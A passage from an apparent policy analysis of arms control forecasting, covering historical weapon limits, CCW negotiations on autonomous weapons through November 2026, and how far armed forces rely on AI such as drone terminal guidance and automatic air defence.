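| Proven battlefield value | No | No | Yes | Yes (reversal) | No |
| Forces planned around the weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (reversal) | No |
| Producers outside any agreement | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A leading state guarding its lead | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes (false alarm) |
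| Violations that others copy | No | No | No | Yes (reversal) | No |
| Last observable stage passed | Yes | No | No | No | Yes (false alarm) |
| Military and civilian versions converging | No | No | Yes | Yes (reversal) | No |
| Draft texts losing their prohibitions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (reversal) | No |
| *Weapon in production or close to it* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (reversal) | Yes (false alarm) |

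Three signals best distinguish the failures from the successes: armed forces planning around the weapon, a leading state guarding its lead, and drafts that lose their prohibitions. Each appears in all three failures and only one of the two successes.

Battlefield value is a surprisingly poor signal, although scholars rank military value first. Neither MIRVs nor long-range missile defences had been used in battle, so their value showed only in budgets and war plans. The last row adds nearness to production because people often treat it as the deadline, but it appears in every case and so cannot help tell them apart.

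Counting the signals would have misled a forecaster. Gas had five signals in early 1922, more than MIRVs or missile defence. The United States had a Chemical Warfare Service, and Scharre and Lamberth recount that its head, Amos Fries, called gas a weapon that "civilized nations should not hesitate to use". The American delegation still proposed a complete ban.

Some scores are debatable. The American experts at Washington opposed any limit on using gas. If their view counts as their government's, the signal of a leading state guarding its lead appears in all five columns and cannot help distinguish between the cases. The scores also depend on the date chosen. In July 1914 almost every cell for gas would have been "No", yet the ban failed nine months later.

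### Submarines and bombers

The Washington conference put gas and submarines into the same treaty in 1922. A forecaster would have given them similar scores, because both had been used heavily in the First World War and both sides had answered violations with violations. But in the Second World War, the armies in Europe hardly used gas, while the limits on submarines lasted a few weeks.

The rules for submarines came from an older law of the sea. A warship could sink an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop a merchant ship, search it, and see the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this lost the stealth that protected it, and it had no room for another ship's crew. German submarines mostly followed the rules in the first months of the First World War. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told their captains to fire on any submarine clearly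 pursuing them. Germany announced in February 1915 that it would sink merchant ships around Britain without warning. It wavered for two years, then dropped all restraint in January 1917.

After the First World War, Britain proposed banning submarines. France and others refused, and agreements in 1930 and 1936 restated the old rules. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey them. But Britain again armed its merchant ships, which could also radio for warships, and within weeks Germany was allowing some attacks without warning. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

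Limits on bombing failed in a similar way. In 1899 states banned dropping projectiles from balloons for five years, and in 1907 they renewed the ban and forbade attacks on undefended towns. A month into the First World War, a German airship missed its target in Liège and killed nine civilians. Draft rules of 1923 barred pilots from attacking military targets they could not hit without bombing civilians indiscriminately. The rules were looser near the front, and no state adopted them. In September 1939 Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Franklin Roosevelt's appeal to spare civilians. Germany bombed Warsaw at once, on the grounds that the city was defended.

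None of the eight signals would have distinguished submarines from gas, because none measures whether forces can obey the rule in war. The list therefore misses one of the three conditions for an open window. Evidence on this condition was available as early as 1915, when Britain rejected an American compromise partly because submarines could not, in practice, give warning and protect crews. A ninth signal would be a rule that removes the weapon's main advantage whenever its user obeys it.

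Scharre and Lamberth prefer another explanation, from Thomas Schelling. Enemies who cannot talk to each other can still settle on "no gas" because the line is obvious, whereas "some bombing" leaves open how much and where. The two explanations are hard to separate because rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances are usually also the hardest to obey.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

The signals failed in the opposite direction on landmines. In 1997, 122 states signed a ban that a forecaster using the list would have given almost no chance. By the mid-1990s more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries. Armies had relied on them for decades, many countries made them, and many governments ignored the CCW's rules on marking minefields and keeping mines away from civilians. Only 14 states supported a ban at the CCW conference in 1995, and the text that members adopted in 1996 still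 allowed anti-personnel mines.

The 14 supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines got one by leaving the CCW talks, where any member could block them. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private groups formed in 1992, met them on the sidelines of those talks to plan the next step. In October 1996, 75 states gathered in Ottawa, and Canada challenged them to return the following year and negotiate a treaty. The resulting Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, prohibits making, stockpiling, transferring and using anti-personnel mines.

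A second such effort, the Oslo process, began in 2007 and covered cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area and leave many of them unexploded. It differed from the CCW in that states committed to the goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting, and included campaign groups, according to Wan, Tefera and colleagues in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. The resulting 2008 convention is less absolute than it looks, because its definition of cluster munitions exempts some weapons that states wanted to keep, such as an Australian artillery shell with two anti-tank submunitions. It still had an effect, since 29 countries had destroyed their entire stocks by 2022.

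The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A forecaster could have correctly predicted that the largest military powers would refuse a landmine ban and still have been wrong to predict that there would be no ban. The organisers changed which states they needed by choosing a restriction that could do some good without the largest powers. The signals are little help in predicting whether somebody will think of doing this.

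By late 2026 both treaties were under strain. The figures below come mainly from ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) and Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026), which report the findings of the campaigns' own monitors.

| | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 162 | 112 |
| States that have left | Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland | Lithuania |
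| Recent use by parties | Ukraine | None confirmed since 2008 |
| Recent use by outsiders | Russia, Myanmar, North Korea, Iran | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran, Thailand |
| People killed or injured in 2025 | 6,929, including by other unexploded ordnance | 1,063 |

Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that at least 927 of the cluster munition casualties were in Ukraine. Between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States announced at least seven transfers of the weapons to Ukraine, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

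The signals forecast the withdrawals much better than they forecast the treaties. In 2023 Russian minefields, part of a defensive line more than 800 kilometres long, helped stop Ukraine's counter-offensive. This proof of battlefield value came two years before the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Lithuanian officials began calling cluster munitions necessary during 2024, and Lithuania's exit from the Convention on Cluster Munitions took effect in March 2025. Scharre and Lamberth had suggested in October 2022 that Russia's neighbours might come to regret giving up mines.

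*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a paper from an Estonian defence institute, explains the timing of the landmine withdrawals. The treaty does not let a state leave in the middle of a war. Ukraine therefore could not withdraw, and in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which has no clause allowing suspension. Ukraine's neighbours left while they were still at peace and could do so lawfully.

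Whether the treaties count as successes depends on the standard. Scharre and Lamberth report that members of the Mine Ban Treaty have removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines. Even the United States, which is not a member, made no new mines for years and exported none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. The cluster munition convention also has a good record, with no confirmed use by any party in eighteen years. But many members gave up weapons they did not expect to need, and several of those that changed their minds border Russia. The treaties have restrained states for which the weapons had little value but have worked less well where that value rose, roughly as the theories of military value predict.

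### Political timing against the stage of the technology

The landmine ban came decades after armies adopted the weapon, and the ban on possessing chemical weapons came 78 years after the gas attack at Ypres. If agreements can come this late, politics may predict them better than a technology's stage of development does.

Wan and colleagues sorted 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021, all in a database at Uppsala University, by their method of checking compliance. Under the strongest method, an independent body verifies compliance. Under weaker ones, states report on themselves or can only raise concerns with one another. Nearly 40 per cent of the treaties have no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

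The team did this work in a two-day research event, so the counts are preliminary. A treaty can also work without oversight. Neither the Geneva Protocol on gas nor the 1899 ban on expanding bullets has any, and armies have mostly kept the bullet ban.

Technology cannot easily explain the cluster of agreements in the 1990s. They covered chemical weapons, which armies had used since 1915, and missiles that had been in service for twenty years. The end of the Cold War is the obvious common cause.

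The end of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, supports the same conclusion. It expired in February 2026 although neither the missiles nor the means of monitoring them had changed much. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When the six months ended, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's limits and that Washington had refused because it wanted a better agreement that included China.

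In September the Kremlin said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). The leaders of the United States, Russia and China agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). A government can make such a statement without giving anything up, so it is weak evidence that a limit is coming back.

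Wan and colleagues conclude that verified agreements need mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable, and that this window has closed. Egel and Vaynman had already argued in the online journal War on the Rocks against waiting for trust. "There is no perfect moment for arms control", they wrote, because states have reached agreements both in tense periods, such as 1987, and in calm ones, such as 1972 and 2002. A government that waits for relations to improve may miss a moment when both sides would gain from a deal.

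Agreements reached during periods of hostility show that hostility does not rule out an agreement. They do not show that agreements are equally likely in good times and bad, and the 17 agreements of the 1990s suggest that good relations help. But good relations do not guarantee a strong agreement. US-Russian relations were calm in 2002, when the two countries signed a treaty on nuclear warheads with no formal verification.

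When states agree therefore seems to depend on politics, and which limits they can still agree on seems to depend on the stage of the technology. This makes forecasting difficult because, as the history of MIRVs shows, politics a decade or two ahead is harder to foresee than a test schedule.

Political forecasts do better over a few years. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, March 2023) called the near-term prospects for American nuclear cooperation with Russia or China "very dim", and New START later expired without a successor. McDonnell also wrote that there was no reason to think this would last forever, a claim that is harder to test.

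### What one signal is worth

Five cases can support only weak conclusions. In an illustrative example, the signal that armed forces have planned around a weapon appears in all three failures (100 per cent) and one of the two successes (50 per cent). But three failures are too few to show that the signal will appear in every future failure.

Laplace's rule is a standard correction for small samples. It adds two imaginary cases to each group, one with the signal and one without:

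- If the window is closing, the chance of seeing the signal is (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.8.
- If it is not, the chance is (1 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 0.5.

The signal is therefore 1.6 times as likely when the window is closing. A forecaster who starts at 50 per cent has odds of 1 to 1. Seeing the signal raises them to 1.6 to 1, or about 62 per cent. Small changes in the evidence move the answer:

| Evidence | Chance of the evidence if closing | Chance if not | 50% forecast becomes |
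|---|---|---|---|
| Signal present | 0.80 | 0.50 | 62% |
| Signal absent | 0.20 | 0.50 | 29% |
| Signal present, with missile defence rescored as "No" | 0.60 | 0.50 | 55% |
| Signal present, with submarines, bombing, landmines and cluster munitions added | 0.86 | 0.67 | 56% |
| Three such signals present, treated as independent | 0.51 | 0.13 | 80% |

Armed forces had planned around all four of the added weapons, but two got a treaty that has largely lasted, so the extra cases weaken the signal. The forecaster's starting estimate also matters more than the signal. A forecaster who starts at 80 per cent moves only to about 86 per cent.

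Planning, guarding a lead and weakening the draft tend to follow from a single cause, which is that a powerful government wants the weapon. In 1970 the United States was building MIRVs into its forces, wanted to keep its lead, and offered terms that suited its own programme. Someone who knew the first of these facts learned little from the other two. The most tempting mistake, shown in the last row, is to multiply the three signals together as if they were independent. All three appear in the three failures and in one success, so multiplying them produces a confident forecast. If the signals are that closely linked, seeing all three should leave the forecast not far above 62 per cent.

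### Hindsight, famous cases and warnings that work

Anyone who fills in such a table today knows how each case ended, and that knowledge affects what they count as a signal. The German staff manual of 1902, which dismissed much of the laws of war, looks ominous because Germany released chlorine in 1915. Historians have less reason to search the manuals of armies that did not release it first. Using forecasts written at the time partly corrects this bias, provided the wrong ones stay in the sample. The House subcommittee's warning of October 1969 is less impressive beside the McCloy committee's warning of December 1970, which misjudged the timing of Soviet testing by more than two years.

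The choice of cases also distorts the result. Gas, missile defence and MIRVs are famous because a great deal went wrong or nearly did. Scharre and Lamberth's historical list includes many quieter limits that have held, such as the bans on nuclear weapons on the seabed, on altering the environment as a method of war, and on weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. In the late 1970s the United States dropped a plan to deploy neutron bombs in Europe after a public outcry, and no country is known to have sought large numbers of them, although no treaty forbids it. Including more cases like these would make restraint look easier, at least for weapons that states do not much want.

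Lists of attempts and databases of treaties are also biased in the other direction, because most weapons never attract a serious proposal for a limit and so never appear in them. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception rather than the rule. For a weapon picked at random, the starting estimate of the chance that no limit is within reach should probably be above 50 per cent.

Warnings can also change the events they predict. In March 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop nuclear tests if the United States and Britain did the same. The three countries took seven months to settle the pause, and McDonnell notes that they rushed through many tests before it began. News of a coming limit can thus lead states to hurry through the stage that the limit was meant to stop. Similarly, governments that feared a war withdrew early from the landmine treaty so that it would not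 bind them if war came.

A warning may also prevent what it predicts. The table records the American laser's closeness to production in June 1995 as a false alarm. But if publicity about that laser helped bring about the ban, the table counts an effective warning as a failure.

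## Talks on autonomous weapons, 2013 to November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2013 without agreeing to limit any of them. The convention had produced the ban on blinding lasers, so it was a natural place to start, but any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. In November 2026 most parties wanted to begin negotiating a treaty, but they settled for two more years of talks on an "instrument" that may not be legally binding.

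### From informal meetings to a draft text

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, and by 2016 they had held three, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to every party and has met regularly since.

In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, which affirm that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans stay responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should check whether a new weapon is lawful before adopting it. None of them forbids a weapon. States struggled to agree even on general language. Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* describes a session at which both countries objected to calling human control a critical issue.

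On 5 October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, urged governments to negotiate a binding treaty by 2026, as Computer Weekly reported. Six weeks later the CCW's parties gave the expert group up to 20 days of meetings over two years to draft "elements of an instrument". Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) pointed out that this was not a mandate to negotiate.

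The group did produce a draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), which describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Agreement on a description was some progress, since Crootof had listed the lack of a definition among the obstacles to a ban. But the text was provisional, and no part of it would count as agreed until the group had agreed on the whole.

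*Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's final session, that diplomats were unsure whether they would reach any agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus that same day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down" but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 such states, including 66 parties to the CCW.

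### Ban some, regulate the rest

Most treaty proposals have two tiers. States would ban some autonomous weapons and accept rules on how they use the others. They would not have to choose between banning nothing and banning all autonomous weapons, including defensive systems that navies have used for decades.

Three imaginary weapons show how the tiers work. A ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles. A drone searches a town for people carrying rifles and attacks them. Another drone keeps changing its own targeting software after launch, so its commander can't predict what it will attack.

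The ICRC proposed in 2021 to ban weapons that are too unpredictable and weapons that target people, which would make both drones illegal. The gun would remain legal, but its users would have to limit what it fires at, where and for how long, and a person would have to be able to intervene.

A narrower version would ban only autonomous weapons that nobody could use legally under existing law. The United States and several allies proposed draft articles along these lines in 2023. This version would probably still ban the unpredictable drone, but it might allow the drone that hunts riflemen, because an army could send that drone over a trench line with no civilians nearby.

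The two versions therefore differ most over weapons that target people, which matter most to campaigners. The narrow ban would mainly restate existing legal prohibitions. It could still be useful by settling disputes about what the law requires. But it might not meet the standard that a draft should forbid something a necessary state has, has ordered or is developing.

### Is existing law enough?

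The law of armed conflict already forbids attacks on civilians, attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. These rules apply however a weapon chooses its target. According to the legal news service Jurist, Russia argued at the 2026 conference that existing law already governs autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier paper in which it said that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

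Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), citing a Guardian report, says that the United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with the law of armed conflict. Israel also considers existing law sufficient, and has argued that autonomy could make attacks more precise.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the law was written for human decisions. For example, somebody has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain at the time of the attack to judge whether the harm is excessive. If nobody does, it is unclear who broke the law when the attack goes wrong. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), "You cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law."

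Governments that think existing law already covers autonomous weapons can reasonably doubt that every new rule is needed, but they would give up little by codifying that law, so the argument is a weak reason to refuse to write anything down. Russia's refusal to negotiate on any terms suggests that it objects more to being bound than to redundant rules.

China has taken a position between the two camps. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined these weapons so narrowly that few armies would want one. For instance, a weapon would count only if nobody could stop it once it had started. The definition would leave China free to build most of the autonomous weapons it might find useful.

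India has called a treaty premature and wants the talks to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto. Ukraine abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution and has an obvious military reason for caution, because a drone that can find its own target keeps working when Russia jams the link to its pilot.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. Other states also supported one, but less firmly. On 22 October 2026, fifty states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate. Under an Irish-led plan, states would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol by the end of that year. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states as supporters during the conference, but some were only "open to" a binding instrument.

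### The votes in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions, but the resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on a text each autumn before the full Assembly does.

| First Committee vote | For | Against | Abstaining | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
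| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| October 2026 | 163 | – | – | – |

The number of votes in favour is a poor measure of support. The 2023 resolution won 164 votes in committee but only 152 in the full Assembly seven weeks later. The 2024 resolution went from 161 votes in committee to 166 in the Assembly, partly because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada recorded votes in favour only in the Assembly, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Changes of this size often occur because delegates are absent.

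The American vote in 2025 is more informative. The United States is a necessary state for most restrictions on these weapons, and it had supported the resolutions of 2023 and 2024 but did not support this one. A new administration had taken office, but the text had also changed. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* explains that the 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish its work "with a view to future negotiations". The United States may therefore have changed its vote partly in response to a stronger request. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports 163 votes in favour in 2026, but that total does not show whether the United States changed its vote again.

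### Geneva, 16 to 21 November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened with Russia objecting to the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the dispute was about the rights of observers. To proceed, delegates met informally behind closed doors, without observers such as the European Union. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes a similar move to an informal meeting two years earlier, when Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers.

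Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres sent a video message urging the parties to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". In 2023 he had wanted them to finish one by the end of 2026.

The most detailed account of what happened next is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. It comes from a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. It gives this sequence:

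| Time | Text under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. A clear majority is in favour, and a dozen states want it within a year. |
| Thursday evening | Square brackets, which mark disputed words, surround all the operative parts. "Consider and formulate" is an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" to "protocol". |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly "specify" and "codify" existing law, adding new rules "where appropriate". |
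| Friday night | The "framework protocol" becomes a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol". The presumption then disappears. |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" is gone. |
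| Saturday, about 4:30 | Negotiators announce agreement to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". |

Russia reportedly asked for the last two changes. Its head of delegation is said to have insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. The earlier changes on Friday night were concessions by the pro-treaty majority, which hoped to win over Russia and the United States. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that states such as Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria gave ground because they feared leaving with nothing.

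The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028, and then recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Campaigners called this a failure. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called it "a significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could look half full or half empty, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

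These judgements differ mainly because they start from different baselines. The result was much weaker than the proposal on the table that Monday. Compared with the group's previous instructions, recorded in UN (2022) and UN (2025), it was slightly stronger:

| Decision | Task for the expert group |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "Consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "Consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
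| 2026 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

In five years the group's task has grown from possible measures to a whole instrument. The verb "elaborate", which disappointed campaigners, was already in the 2021 mandate and does not rule out a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted a binding convention in 2024. The loss of "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more, because those words would have committed the parties to a binding agreement that prohibited some conduct.

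### Who was responsible?

News reports disagree about who weakened the text. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), The Guardian attributed the collapse to Russian objections. The summary in Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also names only Russia. Jurist and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blame both Russia and the United States. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) quotes a Swissinfo report that singles out the United States among the opponents of a negotiating mandate.

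Most of these accounts are compatible. Russia obstructed the agenda and made the final objections. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and according to Løvold, Russia and the United States had both been weakening the text all week. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, although both had signed the call of 22 October.

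Because Russia rejected the text first, nobody learned whether the United States would have accepted the version from 2:00 on Saturday. A government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet while another one blocks it. The American proposal suggests that even if Moscow changed its policy, at least one other government would still veto a treaty, which a forecaster who blamed Russia alone would miss.

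### Declarations outside the CCW

Some governments have tried voluntary declarations on military AI, which cover much more than autonomous weapons. In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The American declaration recommends that armed forces test their systems, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but it does not ban anything.

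| Declaration | Date | Governments endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US political declaration | November 2023 | More than 30 | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul | September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| US political declaration | November 2024 | 58 | Yes | No |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

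Well under half of the 85 countries that attended the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its declaration. The totals are not strictly comparable, because each text asked for somewhat different things and the later REAIM documents were more specific than the 2023 call to action. Some governments may have declined to endorse the later documents for that reason. But the United States had endorsed the Seoul blueprint, which was also fairly detailed, and its decision not to endorse the 2026 declaration is consistent with its vote in New York three months earlier.

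### Signals and ordinary bargaining

Negotiators routinely ask for more than they expect to get, delay, and give way at the last minute. Such changes in position are little evidence of whether the window for a limit is closing. A change is stronger evidence if it lasts, comes from a state whose participation is necessary, and has no tactical motive.

| Change | Reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in favour fall to 156, then rise to 163 | Noise | Absences can move the total this much |
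| India moves from voting no to abstaining in 2024 | Weak signal of openness | Abstaining commits it to nothing |
| The United States moves from yes to no in 2025 | Signal of closing | It is a necessary state, though the text had also become stronger |
| The United States stays out of the REAIM declaration | Signal of closing | Signing would have cost it very little |
| Russia blocks the agenda | Bargaining | It used a similar tactic in 2024 |
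| Treaty supporters accept weaker wording | Bargaining | They wanted to leave with some agreement |
| "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate" | Mostly bargaining | States have "elaborated" treaties before |
| "Prohibitions and restrictions" disappears | Moderate signal of closing | The draft lost its only reference to forbidding anything |

The last of these is weaker in a mandate than it would be in a treaty, because a mandate sets what diplomats work on, and they can still propose prohibitions in 2027. But it shows that Russia would not accept even the prospect of prohibitions, even though it would keep its veto over every later step.

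The two American changes are the strongest evidence, but both probably result from the change of administration, so they should count as roughly one signal. Another administration could reverse them. American support for the earlier resolutions and declarations did not amount to support for a treaty. In 2023 and 2024 the United States preferred voluntary measures to binding ones, and by 2026 it was refusing some of the voluntary ones too.

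### Three ways to a treaty

The CCW remains the only forum in which the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are all formally committed to discussing an instrument. Any text it adopts would have their consent, and would probably be narrow as a result. The expert group reports in 2028, before the next American president takes office in January 2029, so a binding protocol by the deadline is unlikely unless the present administration changes its position. The parties could extend the mandate again, as they have done repeatedly.

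The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote. Its 2024 resolution created a forum for talks in New York, which included states outside the CCW for the first time. In 2013, when Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus, the Assembly adopted the treaty by vote within days. But states can still refuse to join a treaty adopted by vote. No nuclear-armed state has signed the ban on nuclear weapons that a conference set up by the Assembly adopted in 2017.

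Willing states could also negotiate on their own, as they did in the Oslo process on cluster munitions. Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty will now have to look outside the CCW. There they could write a strong text with a ban on weapons that target people. Not all of the 98 states counted in Geneva are likely to join, however, since some were merely open to a treaty and others may want one only if their rivals accept it too.

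A treaty without the main military powers could not prevent an arms race between them, but it could commit its members not to buy or host autonomous weapons and set a standard that lawyers and voters elsewhere might cite. Those effects would be most reliable among states that see little military need for the weapons. States near Russia left the landmine treaty when they wanted mines again, and they would have a similar reason to stay out of this one.

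## How far armed forces rely on AI

Armed forces find a weapon harder to give up once they have planned around it, so a forecaster needs to know which of four stages military AI has reached:

- **Purchase:** a government has ordered it.
- **Fielding:** units have it.
- **Regular use:** units use it routinely in operations.
- **Dependence:** the force could not fight without it.

Armed forces rely to different degrees on weapons that select and attack targets, decision-support systems that propose targets to a human, and general-purpose models, such as the one behind a chatbot, that military staffs use to search and summarise documents.

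### Drones that steer themselves at the end

Ukraine probably depends on uncrewed machines more than any other country. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that machines increasingly hold its front line because Russia has far more soldiers. But people steer most of these machines, so Ukraine depends much less on AI than on the machines themselves.

AI mainly helps FPV drones in the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. With a guidance module, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it even if the link fails. The analyst Kateryna Bondar estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the middle of those ranges, an army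 needs about seven drones per hit without the module and one or two with it.

The pilot still chooses the target, so a drone like this isn't an autonomous weapon. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (September 2026), an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, adds that AI helps drones and missiles navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

A few drones may search for and choose targets by themselves. Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russia had built one, the V2U, to do this. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya could attack without a link to an operator, but it didn't establish that any had selected a person as a target on its own.

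Drone production figures show little about how far armed forces rely on AI. Ukraine's production targets for drones of all kinds this year range from the seven million mentioned earlier to the ten million in *Ukrayna umudunu dronlara bağladı* (2026), from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts current production of long-range drones at about 300 a day. Neither source gives the number of drones that can guide themselves.

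One of the few separate figures for AI guidance comes from Auterion, which agreed in 2025 to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year, so the kits would have equipped less than 1% of them. Other companies make similar modules, so the true share of drones with AI guidance was higher. Both armies can also avoid jamming by controlling drones through a thin optical cable, which reduces the need for AI guidance.

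The evidence therefore suggests that armed forces regularly use drones that guide themselves in the final approach, but at most that they have fielded drones that choose their own targets.

### Guns that already fire automatically

Navies used weapons that could fire by themselves long before this war. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without waiting for a person. The Patriot air-defence system also has an automatic mode. A missile flying just above the sea may come into view only seconds before it hits, so a crew that had to approve every shot would often be too late. Missile defence is the clearest case of dependence on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, though most of the software is much older than modern AI.

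Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that decades of operating air-defence systems have set a standard for human control before any treaty could. The operator of such a system may have seconds to act and little idea why the computer has classified something as hostile, yet governments accept the operator's presence as human control. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people.

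The argument is persuasive for air defence but less so for other weapons. Air defence systems mostly protect a ship or base against missiles and aircraft, and many governments that accept them still want to ban machines that target people. Practice could settle what counts as control over air defence systems while leaving the question open for machines that target people.

### Maven and the first day of the war on Iran

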